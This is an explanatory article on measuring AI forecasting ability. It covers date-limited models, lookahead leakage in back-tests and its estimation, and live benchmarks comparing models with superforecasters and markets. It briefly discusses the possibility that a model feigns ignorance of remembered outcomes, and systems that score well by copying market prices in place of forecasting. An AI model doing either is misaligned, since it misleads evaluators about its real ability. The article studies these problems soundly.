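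Teaching these models to follow instructions was harder, because the usual training examples come from people or AI systems that know about later events. Yan and colleagues had a modern language model turn documents from each year into questions and answers. They allowed it to use only content from the document and common function words, such as conjunctions and pronouns, and a program rejected any example that broke this rule. This keeps later facts out of the text, but a modern model still chose the documents, so knowledge of later events could still have a faint influence on the selection, as it can on a search ranking.

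Tests showed that each model's knowledge ends at its intended cutoff date. The 2024 model, for example, had no information about Claude Code, a programming tool released in February 2025, and made up an answer when asked about it.

The main drawback is the models' limited ability. Each DatedGPT model has 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Murphy cites a rough estimate of 2 trillion for GPT-5.4, over a thousand times as many. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four choices per question, the DatedGPT models that Yan and colleagues report in detail score 23% to 24%, no better than guessing. A related series with 4 billion parameters, called PIT, does no better on that test. Training even one of these small models took about 2,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, and each new cutoff date requires training another model from scratch.

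Other researchers have used earlier cutoffs. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents ChronoGPT-Instruct, a family that includes a model trained only on text available up to 1999. *NoLBERT* (2025) describes a model trained on text from 1976 to 1995. The training data excludes older text because words change their meaning. For example, "running a program" once meant organizing an event and later came to mean executing computer code. Murphy mentions Talkie, a model whose training data stops in 1930, but considers it too weak at reasoning and using tools to forecast reliably.

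These models are more useful as a comparison, since they can't show how well a current system forecasts. ChronoGPT-Instruct is offered as such a comparison. A researcher can give the same task to a date-limited model and an ordinary model of similar size. The difference in their performance gives only a rough estimate of how much the ordinary model gained from knowing the future, because the two models also differ in their training data and in how well they learned from it.

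## Experiments that measure how much leakage inflates a score

A leak in a back-test doesn't always change the score. A model may have read about an outcome in training without being able to recall it, or it may recall the answer to a question it would have got right anyway. To correct a score, a tester needs to know how much the leak improved it.

Finance researchers ran into this problem early because they often test trading strategies on decades of old news. They call the effect of a model knowing about later events "lookahead bias".

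### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for past economic figures, giving it only each figure's name and date. The model's training data ended in October 2023. Its answers for the US unemployment rate were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for months before that cutoff and 0.26 for months after it. When shown a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* without the date, it named the exact day 47% of the time for days before the cutoff and 8% of the time for days after it. Its recall of share prices was less consistent, with an average error of 0.4% for Meta's month-end price but about 25% for the smallest fifth of companies.

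Lopez-Lira and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o would ignore events after a given date when told to. They asked it for the US economic growth rate in each quarter from 1990 to 2023 and told it to use no information from after 2010. When this instruction appeared only in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), GPT-4o correctly placed growth above or below 2.5% in 97.6% of the quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of the later ones. For quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time.

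Repeating the instruction in the question itself had more effect. GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and got 69% of the others right. This looks more like honest forecasting, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether it is, because the model would give the same answers whether it had set its memory aside or had remembered the figures and pretended to be someone in 2010 who didn't know them. The argument also applies to models that developers have retrained to forget something, unless someone can confirm from the model's internals that the knowledge is gone.

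Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether Meta's Llama 2 would use knowledge from after the date of a forecast. They used 1,000 earnings calls, in which managers discuss a company's results with investors, from September to November 2019. They gave the model the opening of each call and asked what risks the company faced in 2020. The prompt said to consider only information up to the call, but 6.8% of the answers included the term "COVID-19", which did not exist at the time. Without that instruction, the share was 12.2%.

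Sarkar and Vafa also asked Llama 2 to pick the winners of US House elections from the candidates' biographies, again using only information from before election day. Its picks were right 70% to 80% of the time, even in races with margins between 0.5% and 2%. Economists commonly treat such close races as unpredictable, and if they are, the model's training data must have included some of the results.

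These tests can prove that a leak exists, but a model may pass despite a leak. They also don't show how much a leak improves the score on ordinary questions, whose outcomes people can partly predict.

### Hiding the names

Hiding which company a headline is about makes it harder for a model to draw on training data about what happened to that company. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, used this idea to estimate the size of the look-ahead bias. They asked GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, whether each of about 300,000 headlines was good or bad for a company's share price. They simulated buying the shares after good news and betting against them after bad news, for one day at a time. They then repeated the exercise with the company's name and main products replaced by "Blahblahblah".

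Hiding the names increased the returns during the training period, but it should have reduced them if GPT-3.5's memory of the next day's prices had been inflating them.

| Headlines | Period | Daily return, original | Daily return, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies of all sizes | Before cutoff | 0.25% | 0.31% |
| S&P 500 companies | Before cutoff | 0.11% | 0.14% |
| Companies of all sizes | After cutoff | 0.16% | 0.11% |
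| S&P 500 companies | After cutoff | 0.06% | 0.12% |

Only the difference for S&P 500 companies before the cutoff is statistically significant at the 5% level. Glasserman and Lin conclude that information about a company from GPT-3.5's training data interfered with its assessment of the headline, and that this hurt its forecasts more than any memorized prices helped. For example, when Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 classified the headline as bad news for Allergan, but classified it as good news when Allergan's name was hidden. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, then fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. GPT-3.5's answer may have reflected the collapse, in which case leakage made its forecast for the next day worse.

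The comparison works only if the model can't guess the hidden name, and with longer texts it often can. Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from passages of earnings calls, and GPT-4 still identified 70% of the companies. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates, and GPT-4o still recognized every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. But GPT-4o identified the company from a single anonymized headline only 7.5% of the time, even among the largest companies, so the older GPT-3.5 probably couldn't identify most of the companies in Glasserman and Lin's headlines.

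Removing more detail makes the company harder to identify but also removes evidence that a forecaster needs. "A company reported weak demand" could describe almost any company and is little help in forecasting a share price. "A smartphone maker reported weak demand in China in late 2018" is more useful, but it points to Apple.

In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) leave the names in and measure how much the model has memorized. In an example from their slides, *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, they ask a model whether Kodak's share price went up or down on July 29, 2020, and give it no other information. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The more probability it puts on "up" and "down" together, the more it seems to have memorized. They then check whether the model's forecasts from headlines predict share prices better in the cases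 it seems to have memorized.

According to *Discussion*, a set of slides about the paper from May 2026, the link between forecasts and returns was about a third stronger when the memory measure was one standard deviation higher. The researchers found no significant effect after the training cutoff. If the pattern arose because headlines about well-remembered companies are more informative, it should have continued after the cutoff.

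### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

The usual check for leakage, which needs no special prompts, is to compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on later ones. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, the tester suspects leakage. If the scores are similar, the back-test seems clean. Sarkar and Vafa recommend reporting the two periods separately, but warn that one may be harder to predict than the other.

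Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can point to leakage where there is none. They gave five leading models questions from ForecastBench and scored each model only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after its cutoff, so none could have memorized the outcomes. They then split each model's questions at the middle resolution date and compared its Brier score with the crowd forecast's in each half. Relative to the crowd, four of the five models did better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. A tester who saw gaps like these between questions from before and after a cutoff would have suspected leakage.

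The models did better on earlier questions because their training data legitimately contained more information about that time. If a model's training data ends in December, it can include the state of an election campaign in December, which helps the model forecast a vote in January more than one in July. Zhang and Stadie call this recency. Like leakage, it makes scores worse on questions after the cutoff than on questions before it. The gaps could also have appeared if the models' training data ran later than their developers stated. But when Zhang and Stadie scored all five models over the same range of dates, the gaps all shrank sharply. They take this as support for the stated cutoffs.

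Leakage can affect a back-test even when the model scores about the same on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the earlier questions were harder, leakage could have improved the model's score on them just enough to hide the difference in difficulty.

Zhang and Stadie prove that no analysis of the scores alone can determine how much leakage inflates them. For questions before the cutoff, the tester sees only the model's actual loss, measured by its Brier score. The inflation is the difference between that loss and the unobserved loss the model would have had without leaked information. The unobserved loss could be anything from the actual loss up to 1, the worst possible score. If a model scores 0.15 on these questions, the inflation could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.85. Adding more questions would make the estimate of 0.15 more precise but wouldn't narrow the range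 for the inflation.

An inflation of 0.85 is implausible, because without leakage the model would have to be confidently wrong about everything. If a tester assumes that the model without leakage would do at least as well as always saying 50%, which scores 0.25, the inflation could still be anything from 0 to 0.10. That range is wide compared with the 0.034 that separated the best of the four models from the worst in Bench to the Future 2.

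### How much a partial memory is worth

To work out which questions a leak affects most, Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information pulls a forecast some fraction of the way towards the true outcome. Let h be the honest forecast, y the outcome (1 or 0) and w the strength of the pull, from 0 for no leak to 1 for complete recall. The forecast becomes

p = (1 − w)h + wy.

Its distance from the outcome shrinks from h − y to (1 − w)(h − y). The Brier score squares this distance, so if the honest loss is b = (h − y)², the new loss is (1 − w)²b. The leak has therefore saved

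b − (1 − w)²b = b(2w − w²).

Suppose a model would forecast 30% without leakage, and the event happens. Its loss would be 0.7² = 0.49. A pull of w = 0.5 moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 65%, and cuts the loss to 0.35² = 0.1225. Complete recall would cut the loss to zero, so half the pull achieves 75% of the possible reduction. Even w = 0.3, which moves the forecast only to 51%, achieves just over half. A model can therefore gain most of the benefit of a leak while its forecast still looks uncertain.

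The reduction in loss also depends heavily on the question. If the forecast without leakage had been 95%, the loss would have been only 0.0025, and leakage couldn't have reduced it by more than that. Leakage improves a score most when the outcome was surprising and the news covered it well enough for the model to learn it. Two back-tests with the same share of leaked answers can therefore be inflated by very different amounts.

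The formula assumes that leaked information never pushes a forecast away from the truth. Glasserman and Lin's Allergan example may be a case where it did. Zhang and Stadie's methods for estimating inflation don't need this assumption, but they measure only the net effect when some leaks help and others mislead.

### Two ways to estimate the inflation

Back-test scores aren't enough to measure leakage, so a tester needs something from outside the back-test. Zhang and Stadie propose using either a known training cutoff or a second model that can't have seen the outcomes.

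If the cutoff is known, the tester can compare the model's loss on questions that resolved shortly before it with the loss on questions that resolved shortly after, for example within 90 days on either side. The model's memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, while its other knowledge should fade gradually as questions move further into the future. If the loss rises abruptly at the cutoff, and not at other dates chosen for comparison, leakage is the likely cause. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

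The jump measures leakage only around the cutoff. A model may remember events from two years before the cutoff much better, because more people had time to write about them. The jump can also understate leakage if the outcomes of some later questions were practically settled before the cutoff.

The tester can estimate inflation over the whole period before the cutoff by using a second model as a control. The control must have no leaked information about any of the questions, for instance because its training ended before they resolved. The method, known as difference-in-differences, has three steps, illustrated here with invented figures.

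1. Measure how the audited model's loss changes from questions before its cutoff to questions after it. If it goes from 0.14 to 0.20, the change is 0.06.
2. Measure the control's change on the same questions. If it goes from 0.19 to 0.21, the change is 0.02, which can't come from leakage.
3. Subtract. The inflation is 0.04, so the audited model's honest score on the older questions would have been about 0.18 instead of 0.14.

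The control doesn't have to forecast as well as the audited model, because a constant difference between them cancels out. But the comparison works only if both models' scores would change by the same amount over time without leakage. If the control is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, its score will hardly change, and the tester will mistake the audited model's benefit from that knowledge for leakage. Nobody can fully check this condition, because nobody knows what the audited model would have scored before the cutoff without leakage.

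### Planting leaks on purpose

To test whether these methods work, Zhang and Stadie created leaks of known size. They further trained two copies of Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-35B, each on 95 million tokens of text that included invented news articles about forecasting questions. The first copy's articles stated the real outcomes. The researchers removed the outcomes from the second copy's articles but kept the rest, so both copies learned equally recent background but only the first learned the answers.

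The experiment used 988 questions on which the original model was uncertain. The researchers randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 articles. They then compared the two copies' Brier scores to see how much the stated outcomes helped.

On questions with no articles, the two copies scored almost the same, with a difference of −0.003. One article improved the score by about 0.01, 16 articles by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. Recent background also helped, since the copy that never saw the outcomes beat the original model by 0.036 on questions with articles. Legitimate recent background can therefore raise a score about as much as a substantial leak, which is why the before-and-after check cannot separate the two effects.

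With 64 articles, the inflation was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicts this pattern but overestimates the inflation on the hardest questions, where the model used less of what it had read.

The jump method also found the planted leak. At the date after which no articles gave outcomes, the loss of the copy with the answers rose by 0.052, while the other copy's loss rose by 0.012. But the true inflation on the questions with articles averaged 0.024, less than half the jump. Part of the difference arose because 83% of the stated outcomes were No, so the model learned to lean towards No in general, which made its forecasts worse on later questions. The jump therefore included both the leak's benefit before the cutoff and its harm afterwards.

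This experiment used one model and a short additional training run, so the figures may not apply to a model trained on the same facts among trillions of tokens. Zhang and Stadie also reanalyzed results from Hubble, a set of models whose developers had inserted test questions into the main training data. One copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by about 21 points, and 256 copies by about 40. Hubble's questions have no dates, so the results show the effect of memory but not whether the methods can separate that effect from the effect of recency.

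### Looking for leaks in released models

Zhang and Stadie then applied the jump method to released models, whose true leakage nobody knows. They measured each model's lead over two control models, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, and checked whether that lead dropped at the model's cutoff. The controls' training ended in January 2026, after all the cutoffs being tested. The controls may have seen many of the outcomes, but their memory should not have changed suddenly at those cutoffs.

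| Model | Training cutoff | Drop in lead at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | April 2025 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.034 |

None of these results is statistically significant. In another test, five models did better on older questions, which the usual check would have flagged. But none showed significant inflation when compared with GPT-5 as a matched control. When the researchers deliberately used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control for one of the five, that model's estimated inflation rose to 0.055.

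The tests could easily have missed real leaks. The smallest effect they could reliably detect ranged from 0.05 to 0.11 in the first test and from 0.046 to 0.098 in the second. In the planted-leak experiment, even 64 articles per question inflated the score by only 0.063, which many of these tests would probably have missed. Also, the developer of one of the five models, another version of Qwen3.5-35B, gives its cutoff only as 2026. Its training data may include outcomes from both sides of the date the researchers used, and this comparison can't detect inflation that is equal on both sides.

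Zhang and Stadie did find one sign of leakage in forecasting. They compared GPT-5.5's back-test with forecasts stored by ForecastBench from the related models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini. Those forecasts were made before the questions resolved, so they can't contain leaked outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage over them fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). At dates with no cutoff, the advantage changed by at most 0.048.

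This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 knew some outcomes from just before its cutoff, but the size of the effect is much less certain. One side of the cutoff had only 60 questions, against 339 on the other, and the comparison with MiniMax and Claude gave a smaller jump of 0.034 for the same model and date. The planted-leak experiment also showed that a jump can be twice the average inflation. For these reasons, adding 0.078 to the Brier scores from GPT-5.5's other back-tests would not be a sound correction.

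The method also worked on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems where other researchers had already documented leakage. At GPT-4o's cutoff, its share of correct solutions fell by 9 percentage points relative to other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share fell by 9.5 points at its own cutoff. Neither model showed a significant drop at the other's cutoff.

### Recognizing cancer trials

In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) audited forecasts of whether large, late-stage (Phase 3) cancer trials would finish or stop early, and found leaks in both the questions and the models. Fezzi gave four models the designs of 675 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, without the trials' names or registry numbers. About three-quarters of the trials had finished.

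The number of patients in a trial's registry description can reveal whether the trial finished, even though it looks like part of the design. When a trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number with the number who actually enrolled, which is usually lower if the trial stopped early. Fezzi measured this leak using the AUC, the chance that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen finished trial above a randomly chosen stopped one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The planned number of patients had an AUC of 0.455, so it was no help. Actual enrolment divided by planned enrolment had an AUC of 0.755, without any other information about the trial.

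A conventional statistical model that Fezzi trained on older trials scored 0.716 with the actual enrolment figure and 0.556 without it. Removing the figure lowered the language models' scores by only 0.024 to 0.051, partly because they had also memorized information about the trials. Given only the trials' designs, Claude Opus 5.5 produced the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of them, which it could not have worked out from the designs. Asking the models whether they recognized a trial was useless because they answered yes for 89% to 99% of the trials.

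Each model also did about as well with only a trial's title and registry number as with its full design. The models may have relied on information about the trial from their training data rather than on the merits of its design.

Fezzi then looked for trials whose outcomes the models couldn't have known. Grouping trials by when researchers posted their results, a common method, didn't work. Results usually appear about a year after a trial ends, so almost all the trials in even the newest group had ended before the models' cutoffs. Claude gave the exact number for 66% of that group too. Fezzi therefore collected 136 other trials that the registry first listed as finished or stopped on or after December 1, 2025, GPT-5.5's cutoff date.

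| Model | Trials identified by exact number | AUC, original 675 trials | AUC, 136 newer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46% | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Both AUC columns leave out enrolment. This is another before-and-after comparison, so the drop may not be the effect of lost memory. The newer trials differed from the original ones and may have been harder to predict. Their dates are also uncertain, because the registry can be slow to update. In 27 of the 136 trials, researchers had finished collecting the main data before 2024, so some outcomes may have been public before the cutoff.

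Fezzi compared Claude, whose training ran until June 2026, with GPT-5.5, which has an earlier cutoff, to separate the effect of memory from the difficulty of the trials. According to the registry, 93 of the newer trials ended between the two cutoffs, so only Claude could have learned their outcomes. If memory explained Claude's advantage, its lead should have been largest on these trials. Its AUC was 0.010 higher than GPT-5.5's on them and 0.237 higher on the 43 trials that ended after both cutoffs. Claude's lead therefore doesn't seem to come from remembered outcomes, but the 0.237 is very imprecise because only nine of those 43 trials stopped early.

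## Live tests on questions nobody can yet answer

In a live test, nobody knows the outcomes yet, so they can't appear in a model's training data or in search results. The tester therefore doesn't need a frozen corpus, a filter or an estimate of how much leakage inflated the scores.

Live tests have other problems. Some outcomes are practically settled before anyone asks about them, so a good score may only show that the forecaster read the news. All forecasters have to answer at about the same time, because someone who answers a week later knows more. The tester can't try a different prompt on the same questions later, and by the time enough of them have resolved, the developer may have replaced the model. Many live questions also come from platforms where people have already published a probability, and a model that copies it will score well without doing any forecasting.

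### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench and publishes its code and data, which Dominus analyzed in detail in *The Copier Line* (2026). According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), it is the only AI forecasting benchmark that includes superforecasters.

Each ForecastBench round has 500 questions. Half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, platforms where people make forecasts. One market question asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The other half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates using regularly updated figures, such as share prices and economic statistics. Ten days before forecasts are due, ForecastBench records the price of each market question, or the crowd forecast on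 platforms without trading, and includes it in the prompt.

Systems that enter in different months answer different questions, and some rounds are easier than others. ForecastBench therefore subtracts a measure of difficulty from each Brier score. For market questions on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.04. A forecaster that gave 90% has a Brier score of 0.01 and an adjusted score of −0.03. A negative adjusted score means that the forecaster did better than the market.

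ForecastBench has a separate leaderboard for models without search or other tools. The market price on the due date would be an unfair standard for these models, so ForecastBench estimates each question's difficulty from the forecasts themselves. It treats each score as the sum of a forecaster part and a question part, so a question on which everyone did badly counts as hard. In the institute's simulations, difficulty-adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true order, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

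The leaderboard shows the results on a scale where higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)).

C is the average difficulty of the market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. The superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions was −0.0173, which gives an index of 75.6. Forecasting 50% on every question gives an index of about 50.

A new entry appears on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because early rankings depend too much on which questions resolve first. The ranking on market questions is still unsettled at that point, with only about 70% of the entries in the top quarter staying there. A preliminary leaderboard gives results after about ten days, but it covers only dataset questions.

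### The parity claim and the objections to it

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no named system had done before. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, though dataset questions suit language models because looking up figures and working out base rates helps to answer them.

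The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Each p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. None is below 0.05, the usual threshold for concluding that a difference is real. But a p-value of 0.14 is weak evidence of equality, since a modest real difference would often produce a value that high.

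The institute also cautioned that the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It added that the confidence intervals overlap a lot and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared eight days later. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. It points out that the human forecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, while superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. Research from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment also objects that some market questions, such as the one about the warmest July, can be answered from a climate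 database with little judgment about new situations.

The human record is also small. Dominus reports that 39 superforecasters answered 90 market questions on a single day, July 21, 2024, and that 57 of those questions had resolved by August 2026. The best AI systems answered none of the same questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. Dominus found that forecasters tend to gain more on the market when the price is near 50%, which could favour whoever gets more of those questions. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. This correction can't show whether markets have become harder or easier to beat since 2024.

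Only new human forecasts can settle the matter. The institute announced another superforecaster round for fall 2026 but doesn't appear to have published any results by early December. On November 19, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander (2026) still cited the July announcement for ForecastBench in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

### Matching people without beating the price

The institute had earlier reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement left open whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly restate market prices.

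Access to the market price helps. ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions with and without it. Across 30 runs, the typical Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price from the prompt unchanged would score higher still, at 70.9, which Dominus calls the copier line.

The companies behind the top entries don't publish their prompts, so their methods are harder to judge. One anonymous entry in the top 30 put 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price. It may have copied the price, but a good forecaster's estimates would also be close to an accurate price. The superforecasters also saw prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

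Dominus tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, against the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The table shows the two that came closest, along with the scores that copying the market would earn.

| Forecast | Adjusted score (lower is better) | 95% confidence interval | p-value against the market | Brier Index |
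|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 | 75.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 0 | | | 72.3 |
| Market price in the prompt | 0.0076 | | | 70.9 |

This result is compatible with parity because the institute compared AI systems with superforecasters, while Dominus compared each of them with the market. The estimates for Cassi and the superforecasters differ by only 0.005, and each could be off by about 0.017, so the data don't show which forecasts better. Their leads over the market are also small enough that luck could explain them, given how many entries Dominus tested.

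The correction matters because some of the 527 entries would look better than the market by chance. Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which here limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. To be the only significant finding, an entry would need a p-value below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, and Cassi's was 0.004. Even if the correction counted only the roughly 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market, the cutoff would be about 0.0006.

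Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are fair for Cassi and the superforecasters, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument holds for the superforecasters, whom the institute included as a comparison from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which drew attention by topping a leaderboard that uses some of the same questions.

The claim that 442 entries lost to "the price they were shown" is also slightly unfair, because the adjusted score uses the price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the one in the prompt. On 3,175 questions where Dominus knew both prices, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. Given enough questions, a model that copied the price in its prompt would therefore score worse than the newer price. The newer price is a reasonable standard for systems that can search the web, since they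 can look it up. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 88% scored no better than the newer price and 75% no better than the older one.

Brier Index figures from different dates aren't comparable. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The new market questions were harder, which raised C in the formula by 37%. Because C is the same for everyone, the increase can't change the rankings, but comparing an AI system's August score with the superforecasters' April score would show a gap that doesn't exist.

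A test by the *Financial Times* supports the same conclusion as Dominus's analysis, though it was a back-test. The newspaper compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI did as well as the market and, in its written explanations, described relying heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says that superforecasters did better, for example by staying at 100% on a rate cut in September 2025 while the market was in the low 90s. That forecast alone gained them little, since moving from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by 0.006 if the cut happens and worsens it by 0.15 if it doesn't.

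### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus runs one tournament for bots, its name for AI forecasting systems, and another for ten professional forecasters, or Pros, who answer some of the same questions. It hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyzes the spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots answered 297 questions and the Pros answered 99 of them. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A bot could still look up a betting market on a similar question.

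The main comparison is between teams. For yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten bots for the bot team by their results on questions that the Pros didn't answer, so a bot picked because of luck is no more likely than any other bot to be lucky on the shared questions.

The head-to-head score comes from the logarithmic score. For a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pros' probability. If the bots gave 72% to what happened and the Pros gave 80%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.72/0.80) = −10.5. Zero means that the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

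| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (worked out from the p-value) |

The Pros have come out ahead every time, but the summer gap has a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in more than nine out of ten such tournaments. The teams may still differ in skill. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the bots could be about six points behind the Pros or six ahead. The result does rule out a gap as large as the one in the second quarter of 2025. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 is no evidence of further progress since spring (p = 0.784).

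An average near zero can also hide differences between questions. In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

In summer, four of the ten individual Pros still beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to the bot team lowered its score, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good software around a model improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the model itself, and that winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average, against 1.0 for the others.

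The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting competition open to both people and bots. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that humans took the top two places in the spring Cup and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had thought a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. Alexander concluded in November that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on ordinary questions, though Metaculus's team results are better evidence that they equal top humans than that they beat them.

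### Betting on markets and ranking new products

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, which takes a different approach to the copying problem by testing whether a model could make money from its forecasts. Prophet Arena collects 20 events a day from Kalshi, a US prediction market. A search model gathers news on each event, and every forecaster gets the same articles and market prices, so differences in their scores can't come from better searching. Each model forecasts several times, with each new forecast made halfway between the time of the last one and the market's closing time.

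For each forecast, the researchers simulated a $1 bet on the side that was underpriced relative to the model's probability. If the model's probability for Yes is 70% and a contract that pays $1 if the answer is Yes costs 60 cents, the dollar buys 1.67 contracts. If the model's probability is right, the bet returns $1.17 on average.

Yang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. The best model, GPT-5, had a Brier score of 0.184 against the market's 0.187, which is a tie given the margin of error of 0.006 on each score. GPT-5 was better calibrated than the market, with an expected calibration error of 0.042 against 0.069, but its bets returned 94 cents per dollar. A model can match the market's average accuracy by staying close to the price, but to make a profit it has to bet where the price is wrong by more than the trading costs.

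Much of the models' accuracy probably came from the market price. In a smaller experiment on 100 events, models given only market data did almost as well as those also given the news. The results are also mostly about sports, which made up 76% of the events, and come from models that are now more than a year old.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, ran a live test in which the forecasters had no price to copy. They chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training cutoffs. A language model condensed each project's page to about 500 words and removed the product's name, the funds raised so far and any comments. The forecasters had to predict which projects would raise the most money. They made all their predictions within 72 hours, and the researchers uploaded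 these to a public archive before the outcomes were known.

Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, with the order reversed the second time. This gave 870 comparisons per model, and the number of wins determined each project's rank. A group of 346 managers divided the same comparisons among themselves. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all the projects on paper, on camera and without AI or search engines.

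The researchers measured how well each ranking matched the amounts raised, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, the best investor 0.45 and the managers together 0.19. Gemini put 79% of the pairs in the right order, against 67% for the best investor. Its lead over the managers is clear (p = 0.001), but with only 30 projects, its lead over the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

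The managers did much better on a measure closer to what an investor cares about. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, so finding the few big successes matters more than ordering the rest. The managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's top five raised 50% as much. For several models, the figure was above 83%.

This test shows that models can judge short product descriptions better than most of the people in the study. It is weaker evidence about real investing, where people can meet the founders and try the product. The forecasts were also rankings without probabilities, so the test can't measure calibration.

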